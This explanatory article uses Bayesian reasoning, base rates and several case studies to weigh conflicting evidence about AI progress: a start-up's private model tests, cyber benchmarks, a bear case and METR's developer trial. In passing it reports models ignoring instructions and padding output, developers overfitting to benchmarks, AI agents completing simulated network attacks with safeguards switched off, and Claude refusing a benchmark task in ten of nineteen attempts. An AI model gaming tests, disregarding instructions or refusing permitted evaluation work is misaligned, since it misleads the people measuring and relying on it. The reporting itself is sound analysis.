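# Reconciling conflicting views of AI progress under uncertain evidence

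## How arguments, base rates and experience count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought. Since about 2022, most public attention has gone to large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can write, answer questions and produce software. People disagree sharply about how fast these systems are improving. The disagreement matters outside the field because anyone who chooses a course of study or decides how much to save makes some assumption about what AI will do over the coming decades. Few people can settle the question through their own research, so they rely on other people's arguments, specialists' forecasts, the history of earlier technologies and their own experience with the tools. Probability theory offers a way to weigh this evidence, and psychologists have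 studied the mistakes people commonly make when they try.

Published views on AI progress differed widely within a few days of November 2026. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more able than any person, might arrive as soon as the following year. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he had thought it was most of a decade away. The same day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the business was starting to fall apart, with prices down, profits elusive and the models still unreliable. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin,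 2026), a Stanford University panel of twelve experts had just concluded that building models with ever more data and computing power, the method behind the main advances of the past five years, was reaching its limits because new, high-quality data was running short and the computing cost too much.

Personal experience may not fit either view of AI progress, and it changes. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalled that, although he studied language models, he considered them toys with no practical use until about 2021. By March 2025 he found them extremely useful in his work. He still thought that models might surpass human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or might only get cheaper and somewhat better.

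### What "AI progress" refers to

Some of the conflict comes from the phrase "AI progress", which people use for test scores, usefulness at work and effects on the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or national security.

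Most test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems, that researchers use to score AI models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart. Test questions also turn up in the text from which models learn, which inflates the scores.

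A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025 the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter. The model may have needed far less time than a person, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of work.

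Usefulness at work is harder to infer from either measure, because models are very good in some areas and weak in neighboring ones. An accountant and a programmer can form opposite impressions of the same model. Effects on the economy may come later still. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming a similar delay for AI, since software spreads over existing networks. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

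A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Even the same people give very different dates for events that sound alike. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that labor would be fully automated by 2116. Part of the 69-year gap presumably reflects the time employers would need to adopt the machines. Part of it may come from the wording of the questions, which can affect answers in such surveys.

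The November claims conflict less once we separate what each is about. Patel wrote about what models can do, above all in AI research. Marcus wrote mainly about money, and the Stanford panel's remark that AI "is not yet paying its way" concerned macroeconomic data and companies' returns. A person could accept all of that at once. But some of the disagreement is real. The panel's view of the limits of scaling is about capability, and *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), makes a skeptic's case about the self-improving AI on which Patel's forecast depends. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. To take a position on such disputes, which definitions will not settle, a person needs some idea of how much to change their beliefs in response to each piece of evidence.

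### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, answers that question, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule, as Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, set it out for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is:

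posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

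Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through a medical case. One patient in five has an illness, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a positive result turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%. The arithmetic is the same for a claim about AI. Someone who gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI will do most of a certain profession's work within five years, then learns of a result three times as likely if the claim is true, should move to about 43%. That is a large change, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Because only the ratio matters here, a positive result would be just as informative if the test came out positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy.

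Evidence can fit a claim and still fail to support it. Orloff and Bloom borrow an example from a textbook by David MacKay, in which two people have left blood at the scene of a crime. One trace is type O, which 60% of the local population has, and the other is type AB, which 1% has. A suspect named Oliver has type O. If Oliver was there, the chance that the other person had type AB is 0.01. If two strangers were there instead, the chance that one had type O and the other type AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The first probability is about 0.83 times the second, so the blood counts slightly against Oliver's presence even though it matches his type.

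A person's own experience with AI often works the same way. A chatbot's failure at a simple request is only weak evidence that progress has stalled, because AI abilities are so uneven that such failures would also be common during rapid progress. If the user would see such a failure with probability 0.7 in a stall and 0.5 under rapid progress, the likelihood ratio for rapid progress is about 0.71, and the failure lowers a 20% belief in rapid progress only to about 15%. The failure is much stronger evidence about a narrower claim, such as that this model can handle this task unsupervised.

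People may choose the ratio after seeing how things turned out. To guard against this, Carlini proposes that those who believe language models have some fundamental limit name in advance a line that, if models crossed it, would make them admit they were wrong. His own line in 2021 was staying coherent for more than a few paragraphs, which he thought a model trained to predict the next word could not do, and models have since crossed it. He still suspects that something will stop exponential improvement, but concedes that he has no idea what.

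### A convincing argument as evidence

Much of what people know about AI progress comes from arguments whose steps they often cannot check. They can still treat the fact that they met a convincing argument as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, then reads a convincing argument for it. Suppose also that they would meet an argument that convincing with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%. The reader may have felt completely persuaded by the argument, but should still think the claim is probably false.

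These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends mostly on the 0.6. If it were 0.3, the ratio would be 3 and the result 43%, as in the medical case. The reader has to estimate how easily a capable writer could have made an equally good case for a false claim. Such a case is difficult to make in arithmetic, where readers can check each line, and much easier to make about the arrival date of a technology that nobody has built.

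Under the same assumptions, someone who looks for a convincing argument will fail to find one with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Failing to find one therefore has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, which lowers a 20% belief in the claim to about 6%. When good arguments are plentiful on all sides, failing to find one is stronger evidence than finding one, which should change the belief only a little.

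A reader who can check the argument is in a better position. Patel, for instance, relies on recent results in mathematics, including AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of very hard open questions. Those results have their own likelihood ratios, which may be far from 1.5. Once a reader has weighed the results directly, Patel's persuasive writing about them should add little further evidence.

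### Selection and double counting

The estimated probability of meeting a good argument for a false claim is as high as 0.6 because people do not meet arguments at random. Imagine nine writers who independently argue for a claim. Each has a 23% chance of producing something convincing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A reader who picked one writer beforehand, and found the result convincing, would have a ratio of 2.3 and could move from 20% to about 37%. Suppose instead that readers pass around whichever essay turned out best. The chance that at least one of the nine succeeds is about 90% if the claim is true and 61% if it is false, which brings the ratio back to roughly 1.5. With thirty writers it is barely above 1, and the reader should stay at about 21%. An essay with exactly the same words is therefore weaker evidence if it was selected from more attempts.

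Selection of this kind affects optimists and skeptics alike. Editors find it much more newsworthy when experts say they were seriously wrong than when experts hold the same opinion as last year. Naam's skeptical essay appeared because the owner of a popular blog persuaded him to write it after a long private debate. This doesn't make either piece wrong, but counting the articles one happens to have read is a poor way to judge how strong each side's arguments are.

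Selection also affects who the authors are. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, gives the example of a community that attracts people who think AI is a big deal, where expecting advanced AI soon is one reason to think so. An outsider who polls that community will hear early dates whatever the truth is. Kokotajlo is wary of the usual correction, which is to push the estimate later by an amount that feels right. The person making the correction has no data on the size of the bias and usually hasn't looked for biases in the other direction.

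Double counting is a separate error. The likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disease. Certain eye problems are ten times as common among people who have it, and an unusual reach of the thumb around the wrist is nine times as common. If the two signs are conditionally independent, having both multiplies a patient's odds of having the disease by ninety, though the disease is so rare that the probability is still only about 0.6%. If the second piece of evidence were instead another doctor's copy of the first doctor's notes on the eyes, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds would rise only tenfold.

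Commentary on AI contains a good deal of such copying, usually in the open. In early November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Within two weeks a reader could have come across four pieces that drew on it:

- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version.
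- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027.
- Patel named the report first among his evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, described how many people were revising their forecasts in response to it.

Suppose the METR estimate deserves a likelihood ratio of 2. Counting it once moves someone from 20% to 33%, while treating the four pieces as independent doublings multiplies the odds by 16 and moves them to 80%. The right figure is probably closer to 33%, but not exactly that, because the pieces also contain modeling and other evidence. Patel, for example, also cites mathematics and figures from OpenAI. The writers were also in touch with one another. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments, and both signed the forecast that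 came out four days after her essay.

Skeptical claims spread the same way. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global wrote that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector. The news site TechCrunch reported it, and Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) repeated the TechCrunch story the same day. Someone who read all three had still heard from only one economist. The Stanford panel's similar conclusion adds a second opinion, but it is not fully independent evidence if it relies on the same national statistics. Readers can check for this overlap by asking what evidence each author had that the others did not.

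### Inside views, outside views and base rates

All of these calculations started from a probability of 20%, which cannot be derived from Bayes' rule. People often estimate a starting probability from the record of similar cases. The present form of this idea comes from psychological research on why plans run late.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand in a finished draft. The estimates clustered around two years, and none exceeded two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox, whose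 own estimate had been as hopeful as the others, realized that about 40% of those teams had never finished. Of the teams that did finish, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. He argues more generally that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that a forecast from the details may be far off.

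The story illustrates four terms that later debates about AI use constantly. The team's first estimates were an inside view, a forecast built from the mechanisms and details of the case at hand. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast built from how similar cases turned out. The reference class is the set of past cases, here the other curriculum teams. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, so the base rate of failure was 40%. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) called the two methods the "internal" and "external" approach. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used the term "inside view" for the first.

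Kahneman and Tversky also explain why the inside view tends to produce optimistic plans. A building is finished on schedule only if deliveries arrive on time, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Planners leave out each disturbance because it is unlikely, but if ten independent disturbances each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. The outside view avoids this problem because a forecaster who knows how long similar buildings usually take does not need to foresee what will go wrong.

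The details of a case should still affect the forecast. Kahneman and Tversky imagine an editor who finds a manuscript among the most impressive 5% and therefore predicts sales in the top 5%. Book sales are very hard to predict from such impressions, so the best forecast lies somewhere between the average for similar books and the figure that matches the editor's impression. The weaker the link between impressions and sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average. Someone who sees a startling AI demonstration and forecasts equally startling economic growth is making the same mistake, unless demonstrations have been a good guide to growth in the past.

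Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the method has limits. An expert can usually think of several reference classes. For a new book, these might be the same author's books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. The narrower classes fit better but contain fewer cases. AI forecasters face a severe form of this problem, notably in deciding whether past economic growth is a suitable guide. Some questions have hardly any reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's examples in 1977 were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia, for which they thought experts had to rely on the details alone. They also distinguished base rates from Bayesian priors. A prior is whatever a person believed before the latest evidence, whether or not it came from counting cases.

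Kokotajlo found that people around him used "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, the opinion of a crowd, a gut feeling that something was improbable, or suspicion of anything that sounded like science fiction. By his rough guess, only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and the term gave the rest undeserved credibility. He recommended dropping it. One reader replied that the term was still a convenient way to distinguish looking for patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. Either way, when someone says that the outside view makes rapid progress unlikely, it helps to ask which cases they counted.

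### Relying on other people's judgment

Some of what people call an outside view is deference, which means adopting a person's or group's judgment because of who they are, without having checked their reasons. Everyone defers on most subjects, and sometimes there is no alternative. For example, outsiders could not examine the evidence missing from the public version of METR's report, so they had to decide how much to trust the people who had seen it.

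Some people defer about the future to superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the combined forecasts of such skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. Their record on AI forecasts is the test of whether this skill carries over to AI. In Bayesian terms, a forecaster's opinion is evidence to the extent that the forecaster would have said something different had the facts been different. A good record on similar questions is the main reason to think they would have.

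Deference makes double counting harder to spot, because an opinion someone adopted sounds like one they worked out themselves. If five friends all expect AGI within three years and four of them got the idea from the fifth, a sixth who asks around could mistake one person's view for five independent ones. Kokotajlo suggests that people keep an "independent impression", what they would think if they deferred to nobody, and state it separately from their final view. Someone might say that AGI seems very far off to them but that many people they respect disagree. The listener then knows which part of the opinion is new evidence.

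## A start-up's own tests against the benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

People who don't want to rely on others' opinions of AI models can give each new model the same real task and see whether it does better. Dean Valentine was well placed to do this because in 2024 he and three friends started ZeroPath, a company that uses language models to search its customers' code for security flaws. They hoped to replace much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their software and report its weaknesses.

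Within three months Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Valentine (2025) recalled in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that after the team simply replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with it in parts of their service, scores on their internal test quickly approached the maximum. The new model made fewer basic mistakes and seemed better at judging how serious a flaw was. After that the company tried almost every major release that promised an improvement. An updated Sonnet in October 2024 helped a little, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 helped less. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made no significant difference, though they scored much higher on public benchmarks. In March 2025 Valentine concluded that recent progress was mostly illusory, at least in terms of economic usefulness. He credited his own product's large improvement since August to the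 team's ordinary engineering.

He later edited the essay because he thought his first wording exaggerated the problem. He told readers that Claude 3.7 was better, but underwhelming. He had not tried GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, because it cost too much to use in the product.

Most of the other start-up founders he asked had also seen good benchmark scores followed by mediocre results. Their agreement is some further evidence because they worked in different industries. It is weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests, since they were all building products around existing models and could all have made the same mistake in switching to new ones. One reader at a market research and consulting firm had seen the opposite. In about six months, that firm had gone from a one-hour training session on free AI tools to automating roughly half of its work for $50 per person a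 month.

### Three explanations and the replies to them

Valentine's least charitable explanation was that the AI companies were cheating. Almost all the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic cited had public test questions, the companies had strong reasons to want high scores, and nobody had ever faced a fraud case for training a model on the answers. Test answers can also get into training data by accident, because papers and blog posts quote benchmark questions without labeling them. Researchers call the presence of these answers "contamination", whether or not it is deliberate. A Google DeepMind employee who had looked into one allegation of cheating replied that the company worked hard to keep test answers out but could not guarantee that it caught every copy.

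The same employee conceded that developers keep adjusting their models to do better on well-known tests. This leads to overfitting, in which the score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure, even if no answers have leaked. The employee thought benchmarks had once been a reasonable guide to usefulness but, because of overfitting, mostly no longer were.

Another reader pointed to tests whose answers were not online. Kagi, a subscription search engine, had compared models on questions it wrote itself. GPT-4.5 answered 69% correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53%, GPT-4o 48% and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Leaked answers probably didn't cause those gains. But Kagi's questions are short puzzles, such as finding the letters you get by shifting a word along a keyboard, so the scores are no evidence that the models had become more useful to a security company.

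That gap between puzzles and work was Valentine's second explanation. People's scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns, help predict how they will do at work, because the two are correlated in people and few people train for the test. Companies do train models for tests, and nobody knows whether the same correlation holds for models. Valentine bet that the first model to master Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer. He preferred to watch a model play the video game Pokémon, which requires it to remember what it learned half an hour earlier. Readers replied that Claude had improved substantially at the game, although the results also depended on its tools and on how well it remembered published guides.

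An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations suggested that Valentine had mistaken narrow progress for fake progress. The employee saw overwhelming evidence of large gains in mathematics and self-contained programming but weaker evidence of gains on vaguer tasks, and considered it an important open question how far the narrow gains would carry over.

Valentine's third explanation was that developers had trained models to sound smart in conversation. Security engineers have far more warnings than they can handle, so ZeroPath told the models to report only flaws that affected a running service. The models followed this instruction only sometimes and kept listing possible problems and near misses. A person chatting with a model can ignore such padding, but in a system where one model's output feeds the next step, the errors build up. One reader got around this by telling the model explicitly when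 to give up, and another by accepting a reported flaw only if it came with evidence that a separate program could check. Their success suggests that the problem was at least partly in how people used the models.

### What private tests miss

A private test like ZeroPath's avoids contamination and measures performance on the work its owner cares about. Valentine's customers needed a model to understand a program too large for it to read at once, work out how the program's security was supposed to function and find where it failed. He knew of no public benchmark for this, so his own results were better evidence of that ability than any published score.

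The results were also for a combination of a model, its instructions and the surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. If a team has spent months fitting its harness to one model, a better model may do no better in it. Readers asked Valentine how much effort he had put into adapting to each release. A developer working on the same kind of product had seen the same pattern, and could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts. ZeroPath has since argued, in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026), that the harness "matters more than the model itself". ZeroPath sells a harness, so it has an interest in saying so, but the training organization SANS reports that the internet company Cloudflare reached a similar view after trying one of Anthropic's strongest models.

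Tests also have a limited range. At the top they saturate, as Valentine's early test had begun to do in 2024. At the other end, a task may be so hard that a model can improve a great deal and still fail almost every time. Suppose a task consists of a number of steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. The chance of completing the task is then the chance per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

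P(success) = pⁿ

where p is the reliability per step and n is the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

When a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its score on a benchmark of five-step problems nearly doubles. A company whose product needs fifty correct steps in a row sees no improvement, because twenty attempts with the 90% model still have a 90% chance of producing no successes. When reliability later rises from 95% to 99%, the fifty-step task goes from succeeding occasionally to succeeding more often than not, while the benchmark score, already close to its maximum, rises much less. Steady improvement in the model therefore looks to the company like a stall followed by a sudden jump.

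Real tasks are less tidy than the formula assumes, because models can correct some of their mistakes and one step may be much harder than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three attempts out of ten. If all the steps were equally hard, that would imply a reliability of about 96% per step. The seven failed attempts still got through about 18 steps on average, further than the formula predicts, so the later steps were probably harder. Because AISI counted the steps each model completed, it could see progress among earlier models, which would all have scored zero if only complete successes counted.

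This explanation only partly fits Valentine's experience. When a reader asked whether performance was leveling off, he said it was leveling off below professional level, both for the whole product and for the individual tasks within it. If reliability per task had been rising quickly, he should have noticed. But he had not tested human professionals on the same tasks, and a rise from 95% to 97%, which would nearly triple the success rate over fifty steps, is easy to miss without many trials.

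### Finding software flaws after March 2025

The weakness Valentine described did not disappear at once. *ZeroDayBench*, a benchmark of 22 serious flaws that were new to the models, tested three leading models from late 2025 and concluded that they could not yet solve its tasks on their own. In April 2026, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) reported ZeroPath's own test of a newer Anthropic model on 435 pieces of code with known flaws. The model seemed better than any earlier Anthropic model, but with good prompts and tools it found at most 28.5% of the flaws, and it raised many false alarms.

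Results from the spring of 2026 were mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Anthropic's much-publicized Mythos model had found one flaw in curl. Work by one security researcher, Joshua Rogers, using ZeroPath and similar tools, had already led to fixes for nearly 170 problems in curl in late 2025. Fewer were left to find, so the Mythos result does not by itself show that progress had stalled. At Mozilla, a single AI model found 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in one version of Firefox, according to ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester, called the curl result real but not decisive.

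By December 2026 the change was very large. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that its designers had tried to make secure, with no deliberate way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could complete, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The difference between the models is striking, but the result does not carry over directly to a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended.

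*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on problems at several levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy problems and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models scored zero on the most difficult, "elite" problems, so those results alone would have shown no progress.

Valentine's view changed as well. When a reader later asked under the essay whether his experience was different since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, someone, apparently Valentine, answered "Completely different" and described the flaws that the company was finding with recent OpenAI models as "crazy". In July 2026 he introduced a kind of benchmark that he had described as missing in his first essay. It tests whether AI agents can find and exploit unknown flaws in important internet software, and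 he hoped the score would stay at zero. Valentine (2026) wrote in *Introducing CatastropheBench* that a zero would mean only that these agents, with these tools and this much time, had failed on these programs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero in the first run, but Claude refused the task in ten of its nineteen attempts, and those attempts are no evidence of what it could do.

In March 2025, his tests were good evidence that the models of the previous seven months had added little to his product as he had built it, and that public scores were a poor guide to such gains. The Google DeepMind employee agreed with the second point. The tests were much weaker evidence that progress in general had stalled. A stall would be expected to produce a flat result, but a flat result was also quite likely if models were improving at other things, if the harness suited an older model, or if the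 work lay below a threshold. Someone who had put the chance of a stall at 20%, and thought a flat result twice as likely in a stall as otherwise, should have raised that chance to 33%.

The tests revealed very little about the following year, partly because they covered such a short period. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on security tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled only once or twice in the months Valentine was describing, and his product may not have been able to use the improvement. Over the next eleven months, the same rate would multiply the horizon by five.

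He had also called finding flaws a good test of whether models were becoming capable outside ordinary programming. Some specialists would dispute that. Thomas Ptacek, a former researcher in the field quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), thought it might be the software problem best suited to language models, because it involves searching for known patterns and gives clear feedback. If he is right, the gains of 2026 are weaker evidence of progress in other kinds of work than they seem. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards growing skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, in which case gains should appear in other kinds of work too.

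### A bear case and the mathematics of 2026

In the same month as Valentine's essay, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, based a forecast on similar impressions. *A Bear Case* (2025) argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. Ruthenis thought that models were good at problems whose solutions appeared in their training data, and at close variants of those problems. He thought people overestimated how far models generalized because nobody knows what the data contains. He expected further training to help where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but not to carry over to much else. He expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". He thought language models would be very useful tools by the 2030s, but that anything more would probably require a different approach to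 AI.

Ruthenis also warned that people can mistake a model's personality for intelligence. He suspected that users loved one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly because it was more pleasant to talk to than OpenAI's models. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o a more appealing manner, people reported that it felt much smarter. Ruthenis had made the same mistake with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports. Its summaries seemed dense and intelligent until he noticed how poor much of the content was. Brainstorming is especially misleading because the user picks out the good ideas and credits the model with them.

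The feeling that a new model is smarter is therefore weak evidence. Users are nearly as likely to have it when the model only writes more agreeably as when it is more capable, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Users can get better evidence by checking the model's work on problems they know the answers to, or by comparing two models' answers without knowing which is which. Disappointment is also weak evidence, since a model with an irritating manner may be better at the work. Programmers' impressions of how much time AI saves them have proved unreliable too.

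In his forecast, Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". In 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Ruthenis assumed that the model had worked more or less on its own, as OpenAI said, but he still did not think that AI was close to escaping human control. He called AI's results in mathematics so far "conceptually stale" because, although no human had managed such difficult constructions, they were built from known pieces by known methods. He conceded that current methods could produce superhuman hacking and superhuman routine mathematics, and might matter as much as the industrial revolution, but he saw almost no new evidence since 2022 that they could lead to unlimited improvement in every field.

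Ruthenis had already said some of this in his original forecast, where he doubted that faster proofs would bring conceptual breakthroughs even in mathematics. But he also predicted that reports of AI producing innovations on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and by his own account of Navier–Stokes, that was wrong. The exception was too vague to settle the matter, because he never said how much mathematics AI would have to solve. "Conceptually stale" is also vague, and he admitted that it might not be quite the right distinction.

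One reader proposed a more precise test. Developers would remove everything about a deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training data, then give the model a textbook and ask it to do research at the level of a good graduate student. The reader predicted that the model would fail. The bear case had also described models as terrible at staying on course through long, complex work. Another reader thought Navier–Stokes already counted against Ruthenis on this point, because thousands of AI agents had kept to a long plan together.

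Ruthenis also remarked that the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 "wasn't all that much". GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it could complete. Ruthenis had already listed hacking among the abilities that current methods could push far beyond human level, so he can accept this result without changing his view of the rest.

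## Programmers who felt faster but were slower

While Valentine was trying out new models in his product, METR was measuring whether AI tools saved experienced programmers any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that ran from February to June 2025. The trial's 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

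Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models Valentine had tested. The developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

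Because chance decided which tasks got AI, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define the tasks before the coin flip. It then calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

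so that a result of −20% would mean that tasks took a fifth less time. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. The tasks in that group had turned out slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and after correcting for this METR arrived at 19%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. Since they had timed their own work, they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. If a task took two hours with AI, their estimate implies that it would have taken two and a half hours without it, while the measured effect implies about an hour and forty minutes.

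METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The trial is therefore good evidence that these developers lost time, but not of how much. Specialists had also expected AI to save time. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine-learning experts expected 38%.

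### Why the developers did not notice

The developers could still usually tell a long task from a short one. The correlation between the time they predicted for a task and the time it took was about 0.6, with or without AI. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to see how much time the tools added.

The screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said working this way took less effort, though one noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. A tool that makes work easier may be worth having even if the work takes longer, and people could easily think they are working faster because the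 work feels easier.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism. They were free to work without AI, so anyone who had noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The other four concerned the work itself:

- The developers already knew their code very well, which left AI less to contribute.
- The projects were large and complicated, and AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code.
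- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and usually had to clean up what they accepted.
- Much of what a contributor needed to know about a project existed only in the heads of people who worked on it.

Individual experiences fit this account. One developer, who had never used a feature of the version-control program Git, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did the work himself.

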